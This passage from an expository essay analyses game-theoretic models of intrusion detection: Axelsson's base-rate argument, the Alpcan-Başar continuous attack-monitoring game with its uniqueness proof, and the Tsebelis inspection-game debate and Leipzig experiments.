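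Cavusoglu and colleagues found that, under the conditions for the rule, the IDS reduces the firm's losses without changing the probability that an intrusion is detected, as with the two-thirds above. A manager who bought an IDS to catch a larger share of intruders would see no increase in that share, even though the purchase had paid off.

### What if the attack rate doesn't respond?

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) also uses Bayes' theorem but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging evidence for it. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is right 99% of the time, a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

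Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations that logs a million audit records a day. It faces two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records are intrusive. This base rate stays the same whatever detector the site installs.

| Detection rate d | False-alarm rate f | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 in 100,000 | 67% |
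| 0.7 | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 1.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Raising the detection rate barely changes the last column. The false-alarm rate limits the detector, and Axelsson concluded that this rate has to be below about one in 100,000 events. In the published test results Axelsson collected, several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though the best came close to the required rate.

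The requirement rests on a guess about how security staff cope with false alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on this and relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. Axelsson also repeated old security lore that a burglar should try to beat an electronic alarm during normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

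The game and the base-rate argument both use Bayes' rule but hold different quantities fixed. Axelsson's calculation takes the attack rate as given, so a better detector raises the probability that an alarm signals a real attack. In the game, the payoffs fix that probability at F/(F+G+M), and a better detector makes attacks rarer. The table shows the difference for the base-case payoffs, again assuming the attacker gains nothing from false alarms.

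| Sensor | True alarms if attacks stay at 1 day in 5 | Attack rate in equilibrium | True alarms in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.8, f = 0.4 | 33% | 20% | 33% |
| d = 0.8, f = 0.1 | 67% | 5.9% | 33% |
| d = 0.8, f = 0.01 | 95% | 0.6% | 33% |
| d = 0.95, f = 0.1 | 70% | 5.0% | 33% |

The last column of the table shows that two in three alarms are false with every sensor, so a new sensor would not reduce the number of wasted investigations per real one. Alarms do become much rarer, going off on 48% of days with the first sensor and about 1.5% with the third.

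If Axelsson's site had the payoffs of the firm with the logs (F = 1, M = 20, G = 0), an alarm would be worth investigating when it had at least a 1 in 21 chance of being true, a much lower threshold than Axelsson's one in two. With attacks fixed at two a day and d = 0.7, investigating would be worthwhile at false-alarm rates of up to 28 in 100,000. But at that rate the site's one security officer, who probably has other duties, would face 28 false alarms a day. The game sets no limit on analysts' hours, and here that omission matters more than any of the payoffs.

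Suppose the defender installs the detector that Axelsson asked for, with d = 0.7 and f = 1 in 100,000, and attackers respond to it. If each event is one round of the game, the rule gives attack odds of 1/20 × 0.00001/0.7, or one in 1.4 million. At 100,000 events a day, that is one attack every two weeks instead of two a day. False alarms still come once a day, so the officer would investigate about twenty of them for every real intrusion found.

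By Axelsson's reckoning, that officer would soon stop paying attention. In the game, attackers would notice and come back, so the officer couldn't ignore alarms for long. The equilibrium therefore assumes that people keep responding despite false alarms, which evidence from power stations suggests they may not do. A site could perhaps avoid this problem by having a program carry out the first response, as long as the program responds the same way however many recent alarms were false.

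Axelsson did not expect the base rate of intrusions to rise enough to help. He argued that faster computers would produce more audit data and that intrusions would probably not keep pace. If intrusions ever reached 30% of activity, the site would have more serious problems than its detector. In the game, a good detector also drives attackers away, which is another reason for the rate to fall. The game therefore gives more reason than Axelsson's argument to doubt that alarms will be believable.

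Which assumption is better depends on the attackers. The model by Cavusoglu and colleagues contains both cases, because it limits how many dishonest users there are. In the example above, the rule gives an intrusion rate of one user in 172. If fewer users than that are dishonest, an alarm isn't worth checking even when all of them break in. In equilibrium, the firm then ignores its alarms, every dishonest user breaks in, and the intrusion rate equals the share of dishonest users, which is Axelsson's fixed base rate.

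Attackers also have to know or guess that the sensor is there, and mind being caught. With a detection rate of 0.7, the rule requires L to be at least 43% of B. An employee who could lose a job over an intrusion probably meets that condition, but someone running a script remotely doesn't. For scripted attacks, it is probably better to assume a fixed attack rate estimated from the logs, as the decision-theory approach does in Cavusoglu and Raghunathan's comparison. Most networks face both kinds of attacker through the same sensor, so only part of the attack rate in their logs will fall when the detector improves.

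## What changes when attack and monitoring are amounts?

In the finite games, each player chooses from a short list of actions, so an amount can appear only as a probability. Defenders more often decide how much to do, such as how many hours an analyst spends on the logs or what share of the traffic a sensor inspects. In the 2004 paper's continuous-kernel game, as Hammar presents it, the attacker chooses an attack effort x and the defender chooses a monitoring effort y. Each can be any non-negative number, and the costs vary continuously with both. The equilibrium is a single pair of amounts, so neither player has to randomise.

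### One kind of attack

With one kind of attack, one response to it and a perfect sensor, the players' costs are

$$J_D = -\gamma xy + ay^2 + v_D(x-y)$$

$$J_A = \gamma xy + bx^2 + v_A(y-x)$$

Each player tries to minimize its cost, and a negative cost is a gain. The term γxy represents detection. It is a product because detection requires both an attack and monitoring. The weight γ sets how much detection matters, and detection lowers the defender's cost by the same amount that it raises the attacker's.

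The squared terms are what each side loses through its own effort, scaled by a for the defender and b for the attacker. When a = 1, the defender loses 1 for one unit of monitoring and 4 for two, so each extra unit adds a larger loss than the one before. The last terms are the outcome of the attack. The defender loses v_D for every unit by which attack exceeds monitoring, and the attacker gains v_A. If monitoring exceeds attack, the defender gains and the attacker loses.

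A little more monitoring changes the defender's cost at the rate 2ay − γx − v_D. The defender should keep adding effort until this rate reaches zero, and the same reasoning applies to the attacker. The best responses are therefore

$$y = \frac{v_D + \gamma x}{2a}, \qquad x = \frac{v_A - \gamma y}{2b}$$

with x = 0 if the second formula gives a negative number. The defender monitors more when attacks increase, and the attacker attacks less when monitoring increases. One line slopes up and the other down, so they cross once, at

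$$x^* = \frac{2a v_A - \gamma v_D}{4ab + \gamma^2}, \qquad y^* = \frac{2b v_D + \gamma v_A}{4ab + \gamma^2}$$

The attacker attacks at all only if 2av_A > γv_D. With a = b = γ = 1 and v_D = v_A = 2, the equilibrium is x = 0.4 and y = 1.2, and the costs are

| Term | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| Price of effort | 1.44 | 0.16 |
| Outcome of the attack | −1.60 | 1.60 |
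| Total | −0.64 | 2.24 |

The attacker ends up with a cost of 2.24, which is lower than the 2.40 it would incur by staying away. That 2.40 comes entirely from the v_A·y term, which applies whenever the defender monitors, even if the attacker stays away. This is odd, but the term doesn't affect the equilibrium because it depends only on the defender's choice.

### Many attacks and imperfect sensors

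The full model has several kinds of attack and several kinds of response, so x and y become vectors, with one effort level for each kind. Three matrices connect them.

The sensor matrix $\bar P$ describes what the sensors report. Its entry in row i and column j is the weight that the sensors give to attack j when attack i is taking place. Perfect sensors put all the weight on the right attack. Suppose instead that the sensors sometimes confuse password guessing (attack 1) with network scanning (attack 2):

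$$\bar P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cost functions use the matrix P, which is $\bar P$ with its diagonal entries negated, so correct alarms lower the defender's cost and mistaken ones raise it.

The vulnerability matrix Q is diagonal, and each entry says how exposed the network is to one kind of attack. The defence matrix $\bar Q$ contains only ones and zeros, with a one wherever a response works against an attack. With x and y as columns, v_D and v_A as rows holding one value for each attack, and diag(a) and diag(b) as diagonal matrices of effort prices, the costs are

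$$J_D = \gamma\, x^T P \bar Q y + y^T \mathrm{diag}(a)\, y + v_D (Qx - \bar Q y)$$

$$J_A = -\gamma\, x^T P \bar Q y + x^T \mathrm{diag}(b)\, x + v_A (\bar Q y - Qx)$$

These are the same three terms as before. If each response works against one attack, the first term of the defender's cost is

$$\gamma\,(-0.8x_1y_1 - 0.8x_2y_2 + 0.2x_1y_2 + 0.2x_2y_1)$$

The last two products represent responses to the wrong attack, which lower the defender's payoff and raise the attacker's by the same amount. This model therefore includes from the start the diversion that looked doubtful in the game with two systems.

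Suppose each attack has the payoffs of the base case. The confusion then reduces the net effect of detection from 1 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the best responses for each attack become y = 1 + 0.3x for monitoring and x = 1 − 0.3y for the attacker. In equilibrium, the amount of attack x rises by 60%, from 0.4 to about 0.64, while the amount of monitoring y barely falls, from 1.2 to about 1.19.

The matrix covers fewer errors than it seems to. Hammar's slides define the quality of detection for attack i as the diagonal entry divided by the sum of its row, so a sensor that misses half of all attacks but never confuses two kinds of attack scores 1. The false-alarm term is also zero when x is zero, so harmless traffic never sets off an alarm in the model, whereas in Axelsson's example it caused almost all the false alarms.

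### Why there is exactly one equilibrium

A game in which players choose amounts may have no equilibrium in fixed amounts, or several. *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965) gives conditions under which there is exactly one, and the 2004 paper relies on these conditions.

The existence theorem requires each player's set of possible efforts to be convex, closed and bounded, and each player's cost to be continuous and convex in that player's own effort. The squared effort terms make the costs convex. Effort has no upper limit, so the sets are unbounded, and Hammar's slides address this by noting that costs grow without limit as efforts do. In the one-attack base case, the attacker never wants more than 1 unit of attack, even with no monitoring, and against at most 1 unit the defender never wants more than 1.5 units of monitoring. Larger efforts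 can therefore be ruled out without changing the equilibria, and the theorem applies to the game that remains.

Alpcan and Başar note in the appendix to their book that strictly convex costs guarantee a unique equilibrium in a zero-sum game but not in a nonzero-sum one. Suppose two defenders share a network and choose monitoring levels y₁ and y₂. Each defender's cost is 3y₁y₂ for duplicated work, plus the square of their own monitoring level, minus a benefit of 2 for each unit of their own monitoring. Each cost is strictly convex in the defender's own monitoring level, but the game has three equilibria. Either defender can monitor at level 1 while the other does none, or both can monitor at level 0.4.

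Rosen's uniqueness condition looks at the slopes of both players' costs together. For the one-attack intrusion game, collect the rate at which each player's cost changes with that player's own effort:

$$g(y,x) = \begin{pmatrix} 2ay - \gamma x - v_D \\ 2bx + \gamma y - v_A \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix G records how these two rates change with y and x. Adding G to its own transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped) gives

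$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2a & -\gamma \\ \gamma & 2b \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G + G^T = \begin{pmatrix} 4a & 0 \\ 0 & 4b \end{pmatrix}$$

The γ terms cancel because detection enters the two costs with opposite signs. This leaves a diagonal matrix with positive entries, which is positive definite, so the equilibrium is unique by Rosen's theorem. For the two defenders, the interaction has the same sign in both costs. The off-diagonal entries therefore add up to 6 instead of cancelling, and the matrix is not positive definite.

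The full game works in the same way. Its matrix is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2\,\mathrm{diag}(a) & \gamma (P\bar Q)^T \\ -\gamma P \bar Q & 2\,\mathrm{diag}(b) \end{pmatrix}$$

and adding the transpose again leaves only the prices of effort, each multiplied by four. Confused sensors or overlapping responses therefore can't produce a second equilibrium.

The reason the cancellation matters takes only a few lines to show. Suppose the game had two equilibria, z and z′. At z, neither player can lower their cost by moving toward their part of z′, so g(z)·(z′ − z) ≥ 0. In the same way, g(z′)·(z − z′) ≥ 0. Adding the two gives

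$$(g(z') - g(z)) \cdot (z' - z) \le 0$$

But if the two equilibria differ by Δx in attack and Δy in monitoring, the left side equals 2a(Δy)² + 2b(Δx)² − γΔxΔy + γΔxΔy. The last two terms cancel and the rest is positive, which is a contradiction. Sakos (2025) treats equilibria in general along these lines in the lecture notes *Foundations of Variational Inequalities*.

The same cancellation completes the existence proof for the full game. If we put a high ceiling on every effort, the game has an equilibrium. At that equilibrium, twice the total cost of effort is at most v_D·Q̄y + v_A·Qx. The left side grows with the square of effort and the right side only in proportion to it, so the efforts stay below a bound that does not depend on the ceiling, and a high enough ceiling does not affect the equilibrium.

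The proof still works if detection matters more to one player than to the other. If it mattered twice as much to the attacker, for example, halving all of the attacker's costs would leave the attacker's choices unchanged, and the terms would cancel again. But the same matrix P must appear in both players' costs. If the attacker didn't care about misdirected responses, the terms wouldn't fully cancel, and uniqueness would depend on how large the remaining interaction was compared with the prices of effort. *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) extends Rosen's condition and uses the extended version to guarantee uniqueness in some concave games.

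### The closed form, and when it holds

Let θ_D and θ_A be the efforts that the players would choose if detection had no weight (γ = 0). Their entries are the entries of v_D Q̄ divided by 2a and those of v_A Q divided by 2b. The best responses in the full game are

$$y = \left[\theta_D - \gamma\,\mathrm{diag}(2a)^{-1}\bar Q^T P^T x\right]^+, \qquad x = \left[\theta_A + \gamma\,\mathrm{diag}(2b)^{-1}P\bar Q y\right]^+$$

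where the plus sign means that zero replaces any negative entry. If no entry is negative, we can substitute one equation into the other and solve:

$$x^* = (I+Z)^{-1}\left[\theta_A + \gamma\,\mathrm{diag}(2b)^{-1}P\bar Q\,\theta_D\right]$$

$$y^* = (I+\bar Z)^{-1}\left[\theta_D - \gamma\,\mathrm{diag}(2a)^{-1}\bar Q^T P^T \theta_A\right]$$

Here I is the identity matrix, $Z = \gamma^2\,\mathrm{diag}(2b)^{-1}P\bar Q\,\mathrm{diag}(2a)^{-1}\bar Q^T P^T$, and $\bar Z$ is the same product with the defender's factors, $\mathrm{diag}(2a)^{-1}\bar Q^T P^T$, moved to the front. In the base case θ_D = θ_A = 1 and Z = 1/4, so x = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 and y = 1.5/1.25 = 1.2, as before.

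The theorem requires γ to be small enough, a condition meant to guarantee that all efforts are positive. In the one-attack game, this means 2av_A > γv_D, or γ < 2 in the base case. For several attacks, the condition in Hammar's slides compares γ with a ratio whose numerator is the largest entry of θ_A, but it should be the smallest. Suppose a second attack has its own response and the base-case values, except that it is worth only 0.5 to the attacker. The printed condition still holds because the first attack is profitable enough, but the closed form gives an effort of −0.2 for the second.

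Even the corrected condition can fail when one response works against two attacks. Suppose the attacks are worth 8 and 2 to the attacker and 1 each to the defender, with the prices and γ still equal to 1. The condition allows any γ below 2, but the closed form gives the second attack a negative effort, −1/6. The first attack draws so much monitoring that the second is no longer worthwhile for the attacker, so the actual equilibrium is x = (2.8, 0) and y = 2.4.

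It is safer to compute the closed form and check the signs of its entries. If no entry is negative, the result satisfies both best-response equations, so it is the unique equilibrium. If any entry is negative, the solution has to come from the equations with the plus signs.

### Do the players get there?

Alpcan and Başar's appendix describes a simple way to compute an equilibrium, in which each player repeatedly gives their best response to the other's last choice. If both start at zero in the base case, the attack efforts are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.44 and 0.41, and the monitoring efforts are 1, 1.5, 1.25, 1.13, 1.19 and 1.22. Attack effort settles at 0.4 and monitoring effort at 1.2. In the simplest finite game, the same procedure cycles forever. The procedure requires each player to know only their own cost function and the opponent's last effort, though a defender seldom sees the attacker's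 effort directly.

This procedure may not find the equilibrium, even when it is unique. If γ rises to 3 and v_A to 8, the equilibrium is x = 0.77 and y = 2.15. Starting from zero, the players soon settle into a four-step cycle in which attack effort is 2.5 for two steps and then 0 for two, while monitoring jumps between 1 and 4.75. When detection matters this much, each side overreacts to the other, and their choices cycle as they do in the finite game.

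### A defender who watches for attacks that never come

If the attacker gains nothing from attacking (v_A = 0), it chooses x = 0. The defender still chooses y = v_D/2a = 1, and its cost function then equals −1, which is a gain. In the simplest finite game, by contrast, the defender does not monitor when an undetected attack brings the attacker no benefit (B = 0).

This happens because the loss term v_D(x − y) gives the defender v_D for every unit of monitoring, whether or not there is an attack. The damage, v_D·x, doesn't affect the defender's choice because it depends only on the attacker's effort. If each unit of attack did a hundred times more damage but a unit of monitoring was worth the same, the defender's best response would not change.

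Monitoring may well have other uses, such as finding faulty equipment or satisfying an auditor, and these could justify including the term. But there is no reason for their value to equal the damage from an attack.

The term also affects deterrence. Whenever v_A is 1 or less in the base case, the attacker does not attack, but the defender keeps monitoring at y = 1, as if it had committed to doing so. In the finite game, the defender would stop monitoring once the attacks stopped.

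An obvious repair is to let monitoring cancel the damage but do no more, so that the defender's loss is v_D(x − y) when attack exceeds monitoring and zero otherwise, with the same change to the attacker's gain. With the base-case numbers, the defender then does no monitoring if there is no attack. The attacker responds with x = 1, the defender matches it with y = 1, and the attacker returns to x = 0. No pair of fixed amounts is therefore an equilibrium. Rosen's theorem doesn't apply here because the attacker's cost is no longer convex.

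The repaired game has an equilibrium in which the attacker randomises and the defender monitors at a constant level of 0.34. At that level the attacker is indifferent between doing nothing and attacking with an effort of 0.83. The attacker attacks on about 24% of days, which makes 0.34 the defender's best choice.

| | Original loss term | Loss that stops at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Attack effort | 0.4 every day | 0.83 on one day in four |
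| Monitoring effort | 1.2 | 0.34 |
| Monitoring if the attacker gains nothing | 1 | 0 |

The recommended monitoring falls by more than two-thirds, although the prices, the detection term and the values v_D and v_A stay the same. Anyone using the 2004 game to set a monitoring level would first need to be sure about the loss term, and the repaired version seems closer to how damage works.

### Other assumptions that matter

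Each player has a single best amount of effort because the prices are squared. Suppose instead that effort has a constant price, 3 per unit for the defender and 1 for the attacker, and everything else stays as in the base case. The defender's cost then changes with monitoring at the rate 1 − x, so the defender wants no monitoring if x is below 1 and as much as possible if x is above 1. The attacker's cost changes with attack at the rate y − 1. The only equilibrium is x = y = 1, where both players are indifferent. As in the finite game, each side's effort there depends on the other side's prices and values.

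The simplest finite game is itself a game of amounts. Each player's average payoff is linear in p and in q, with an interaction term pq, so the two probabilities act as amounts with constant unit costs and a maximum of 1. *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* (2022) uses this form for attacks on several targets. Each player spreads probability across the targets, up to a total of 1, and attacking and defending each have their own constant cost. The attacker gains by attacking an unprotected target but not a protected one.

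Whether rising or constant prices are more realistic depends on what the effort consists of. Analysts' hours probably do get more expensive, because the first hours come from slack time and later ones from overtime or time taken from other work. A program that reads logs costs about the same per log until the hardware reaches capacity. An attacker has to write or obtain a password-guessing script first, but after that an extra thousand guesses take almost no effort.

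That suggests a fixed cost of attacking, which the squared price leaves out. Attacking saves the attacker 0.16 compared with staying away when monitoring is y = 1.2, and 0.25 when y = 1. If starting an attack costs 0.2, the attacker stays away at y = 1.2, the defender then lowers monitoring to 1, and the attacker attacks again. So a small fixed cost is also enough to remove the equilibrium in fixed amounts.

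The model puts no ceiling on effort, but real monitoring often has one. If y is the share of traffic that the defender inspects, it cannot reach the equilibrium value of 1.2. With a ceiling of 1, the defender inspects everything and the attacker raises x from 0.4 to 0.5. The uniqueness proof still works with this ceiling, which makes the set of efforts bounded. A limited budget that the defender has to divide among several targets changes the problem more.

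The model also assumes that both players know the sensor matrix. If the defender believes that the sensors that confuse password guessing with scanning are perfect, the defender chooses y = 1.2 for each attack instead of 1.19, which makes almost no difference to the cost. But the defender expects an attack effort of 0.4, and the actual effort is 0.64. That error would be serious for a defender using the logs to judge whether the network is under more attack than usual. An attacker who has bought the same commercial detector and practised on it may know the matrix better than the defender does. The 2004 paper later lets the matrix change over time, as sensors improve or fail.

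### What could an "amount of attack" be?

In their book, Alpcan and Başar say only that each action has a "continuous intensity value". At the end of the slides, Hammar asks whether cyber attacks are continuous at all and whether the richer analysis makes sense in practice.

Some attacks clearly vary in amount. Someone jamming a wireless signal chooses how much power to use, and more power disrupts more communication but drains the battery faster. Manshaei and colleagues note that games about jamming and eavesdropping often count payoffs in energy used or data delivered, which engineers can measure. Similarly, an attacker flooding a server chooses how much traffic to send, and one scanning a network for weak machines chooses how fast to scan. A faster scan finds more machines but is easier to notice.

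Other attacks come in whole numbers. *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2012) models a defender who must decide whether an intruder is a spy or a spammer. The spy mainly wants the file server and chooses how many times to attack it during a fixed period. More attacks bring more benefit but make the spy easier to recognise. The defender sets a threshold number of attacks and treats any intruder above it as a spy.

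The trade-off is the same as in the 2004 game, but the equilibrium is in mixed strategies. The defender picks a threshold at random, with equal probability, from a set that includes very high ones, and the spy's number of attacks follows a truncated version of the spammer's distribution. A threshold creates a jump, because one attack too many gets the spy caught. If the threshold were fixed, the spy would stop just below it. Letting players choose amounts therefore makes randomising unnecessary only if the costs are also smooth and convex, and under threshold detection they are neither.

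Many of the most damaging intrusions don't come in amounts. One employee opens one attachment, and the attacker is in. For these, it helps to read x, like p in the finite game, as a measure of how many people attack. Suppose that each possible attacker makes one attempt, worth v_A less an expected loss of γy from detection, and that their costs of attacking spread evenly from zero upward, with 1/(2b) attackers for each unit of cost. Everyone whose cost is below v_A − γy attacks, so the number of attackers is

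$$x = \frac{v_A - \gamma y}{2b}$$

This is exactly the attacker's best response in the 2004 game, but it doesn't require a single planner, and no attacker has to choose an intensity or face a squared cost. The assumption about squared costs is replaced by one about how much attackers differ. That assumption fits a mixture of insiders, competitors and hobbyists fairly well. It fits a thousand people running the same free script much worse, because their costs are all close to zero, so they would all attack as long as γy was below v_A and all stop once it was above.

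## Do the two versions agree on what drives monitoring?

The finite game and the continuous-kernel game agree on how the attacker's payoffs affect monitoring, but not on how the defender's payoffs do. In both, the defender monitors more when attacks become more profitable and less when they become costlier for the attacker. If attacks do more damage, the defender monitors more in the continuous-kernel game but as often as before in the finite game.

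The table makes similar changes to both games, starting from their base cases.

| Change | Finite: attack | Finite: monitoring | Continuous: attack | Continuous: monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| More damage (M from 15 to 30, v_D from 2 to 3) | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| Costlier monitoring (F from 10 to 20, a from 1 to 2) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| More profitable attacks (B from 10 to 20, v_A from 2 to 3) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
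| Costlier attacks (L from 5 to 10, b from 1 to 2) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 1.11 |

The finite columns show probabilities and the continuous columns show amounts, so only the directions of change are comparable. Wherever a probability changes, the corresponding amount changes in the same direction, but the amounts also change where the probabilities stay fixed.

The comparison in the last row is slightly inexact, because the attacker incurs b whether or not the defender catches the attack. The weight of detection in the attacker's cost is a closer match for the penalty L. Raising that weight from 1 to 1.5 while keeping the defender's at 1 lowers attack effort from 0.40 to 0.18 and monitoring from 1.20 to 1.09, which is the same pattern.

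### Where the difference comes from

Changing the defender's payoffs changes the defender's best responses but not the attacker's, so the equilibrium moves along the attacker's best-response curve. In the continuous base case, that curve is the line x = 1 − y/2, where x is attack effort and y is monitoring. Raising v_D from 2 to 3 lowers attack effort from 0.4 to 0.2 and raises monitoring from 1.2 to 1.6.

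In the finite game, the attacker's curve is a step at a monitoring rate of two-thirds, where the attacker switches from attacking every day to never attacking. Moving along the step changes the attack probability but not the monitoring rate.

The result therefore depends on how gradually attackers respond to monitoring, which the attacker's price b controls in the continuous game. If b is 0.1 instead of 1, the same rise in v_D still halves the attack effort, but monitoring rises only from 1.71 to 1.86, or 8% instead of 33%. As b approaches zero, the continuous game behaves increasingly like the finite one.

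The loss term matters as much as the price. In the repaired version of the continuous game, where monitoring can at most cancel the damage, the attacker's indifference fixes monitoring at 0.34. If v_D rises from 2 to 3, monitoring stays at 0.34 and the share of days with an attack falls from 24% to 18%. So each kind of game can produce the other's result, as the finite game does when attackers differ in B and L.

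A firm that has just put something valuable on its network therefore can't tell from either game whether to monitor more. It needs to know how many attackers a little more monitoring would deter. If attackers differ widely in what they have to lose, the firm should probably monitor more. If they are nearly all alike, the extra monitoring deters either none of them or all of them.

### Tsebelis on crime and punishment

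Political scientists and economists had already argued over the finite result, using police and criminals instead of defenders and attackers. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) compared deciding whether to go out without an umbrella when it may rain with deciding whether to speed when the police may be about. Unlike the chance of rain, the chance of meeting the police depends on how many people speed. Tsebelis called ignoring this difference the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who believed he was alone on his island.

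Tsebelis's game has the same cycle of best responses as the simplest intrusion game, so a higher fine leaves the rate of speeding unchanged and lowers the rate of enforcement. Drivers may slow down at first, but the police then patrol less and drivers speed up again. Rewarding good behaviour doesn't reduce offending either. In the Munich ticket game, cutting the fare from 3 euros to 2 would let the company check one passenger in thirty instead of one in twenty, but one passenger in ten would still ride free. Tsebelis concluded that anyone who wants less crime should change the payoffs of the police.

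Tsebelis also thought that higher penalties helped an organisation by letting it monitor less. In the simplest intrusion game, other losses cancel that saving. If L rises from 5 to 10, the defender saves 100 over 90 days by monitoring less when there is no attack, but it loses another 75 to missed attacks and gains 25 less from caught ones.

Tsebelis's evidence was indirect. A 1978 review of crime studies for the US National Academy of Sciences had found no rigorous confirmation that harsher penalties deter crime. This fits the game's prediction, but it is weak support because poor studies or criminals' ignorance of the penalties could also explain it. Tsebelis (1990) restated the argument and claimed that the result holds under a wide variety of conditions.

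### The replies

Bianco argued that the game should be repeated rather than played once, and Ordeshook objected to its having only two players (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990, *Crime and Punishment*). Pradiptyo (2007, *Does Punishment Matter?*) split the payoffs into their parts, rebuilt the game from empirical findings, and concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all.

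I think the more damaging reply came from economics, and it concerns the difference between the two intrusion games. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, argued that the result fails if the police move first. They said that if both sides move at the same time, it holds only when the choices are discrete and the changes in payoffs are small. When criminals and police choose amounts along a continuum, there is an equilibrium without randomising, and penalties affect crime.

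According to Franckx's *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (2002), Tsebelis replied in 1993 that these results came from the non-linear payoffs. The intrusion games support this, since the continuous game has the same pattern as the finite game when unit costs are constant but loses it when costs are non-linear. Real costs are often non-linear, however, so this doesn't settle the dispute in Tsebelis's favour.

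Franckx worked out what "small" means when an offender has several discrete options. Suppose a factory can spend 10 to comply fully with a pollution rule, 4 to comply partially, or nothing. An inspection costs the agency 6 and is worth 0 to it if the factory complies fully, 3 if it complies partially, and 12 if it doesn't comply at all. The fine is 14 for partial compliance and 20 for none. In equilibrium, the agency inspects half the time, and the factory complies fully half the time and not at all otherwise.

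If the larger fine rises to 22, the agency inspects 45% of the time and the factory behaves as before, as Tsebelis predicted. If it rises to 40, inspections become so rare that partial compliance is cheaper than full compliance. The factory then complies partially two-thirds of the time and does nothing the other third. So a fine determines which options the offender mixes, but not the probabilities it gives them. Attackers who can choose between a quiet intrusion and a noisy one might well switch in the same way.

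Sometimes the defender's best choice is the same whatever the attacker does. Franckx begins with an agency for which an inspection costs more than catching any violation is worth. It never inspects, everyone violates, and fines make no difference. A defender may instead benefit from monitoring even on days without an attack (F is then negative), perhaps because monitoring also finds faulty equipment. This defender monitors every day whatever B and L are. Because it keeps monitoring when attacks stop, a higher penalty can deter attacks. If monitoring catches 60% of attacks and B = 10, an attacker gains 1 on average per attack when L = 5 and loses 2 when L = 10, so the higher penalty stops attacks.

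The defender in the continuous base case is close to this position, because the doubtful loss term accounts for 1 of its 1.2 units of monitoring.

Tsebelis also claimed that players don't need to be clever to reach the equilibrium, because they would get there by switching to whatever has been working better. This is true only on average, because in the standard version of that process, where the more successful action spreads in proportion to its advantage, the rates of crime and enforcement circle the equilibrium without settling on it. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) studies the same question with evolutionary game theory and, as its title indicates, argues that the paradox disappears in finite populations.

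### What people did in the laboratory

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested Tsebelis's prediction with 196 people. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, fully describe what appears to be the same experiment, run at the University of Leipzig.

Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half then became potential thieves and half inspectors, and they kept these roles for 30 rounds. In each round the computer randomly grouped two potential thieves with two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector watched one of the potential thieves and could pay 5 points to inspect, earning 10 if there had been a theft. A caught thief lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some groups started with the low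 penalty and others with the high one.

In equilibrium, theft should have stayed at 50% (the inspection cost of 5 over the reward of 10) under both penalties. Inspection should have fallen from 83% (5/6) to 20% (5/25).

| | Equilibrium, low penalty | Equilibrium, high penalty | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 50% | 50% | above 50% at the low penalty, below 50% at the high one |
| Inspection | 83% | 20% | fell with the higher penalty, but by much less than predicted |

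The higher penalty cut the odds of a theft by about two-thirds, a stronger effect than it had on inspection. The inspectors didn't cut back enough at the high penalty. They inspected more than 20% of the time, so stealing lost money on average and people stole less. With theft below 50%, inspecting also lost money on average, but the inspectors kept doing it.

Rauhut and Junker then simulated players whose choices were partly rational and partly random, and concluded that punishment deters because people reason imperfectly. If people only tend to choose the action with the higher payoff, a small change in monitoring changes the number of thefts slightly, instead of switching everyone between stealing and not stealing. That may be why both rates fell, as in the continuous game, although nobody in Leipzig was choosing an amount.

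The players also had only 15 rounds at each penalty, and Rauhut found that they learned slowly, so longer play might have brought them closer to the equilibrium. But the inspectors learned after every round whether their opponent had stolen, even when they hadn't inspected. A network defender who wasn't monitoring may not find out about an attack for months, so I expect adjustment to be slower on real networks than in the laboratory.

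Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, compared fines for people who broke a rule with bonuses for people who kept it. They found that fines deterred violations. Unlike Tsebelis, they had expected this, because standard theory predicts that in their game fines deter violations and bonuses encourage them.

The predictions probably differ because of who receives the fine. In Leipzig the inspector's reward was 10 whatever the fine was, and in Tsebelis's game the police gain nothing from a larger fine. In the ticket game, the company keeps the fine. Doubling it from 60 euros to 120 makes checks more worthwhile to the company, so the share of passengers riding free falls from 10% to 5%, and the checking rate also halves. If the fine stayed at 60 euros and the company paid 3 euros to every honest passenger it checked, checks would cost it more and free riding would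 rise to 14%.

A firm doesn't usually receive anything when its attacker goes to prison, so Tsebelis's version seems the better fit for most networks. The Leipzig experiment is therefore the more relevant of the two.

### Announcing the monitoring rate

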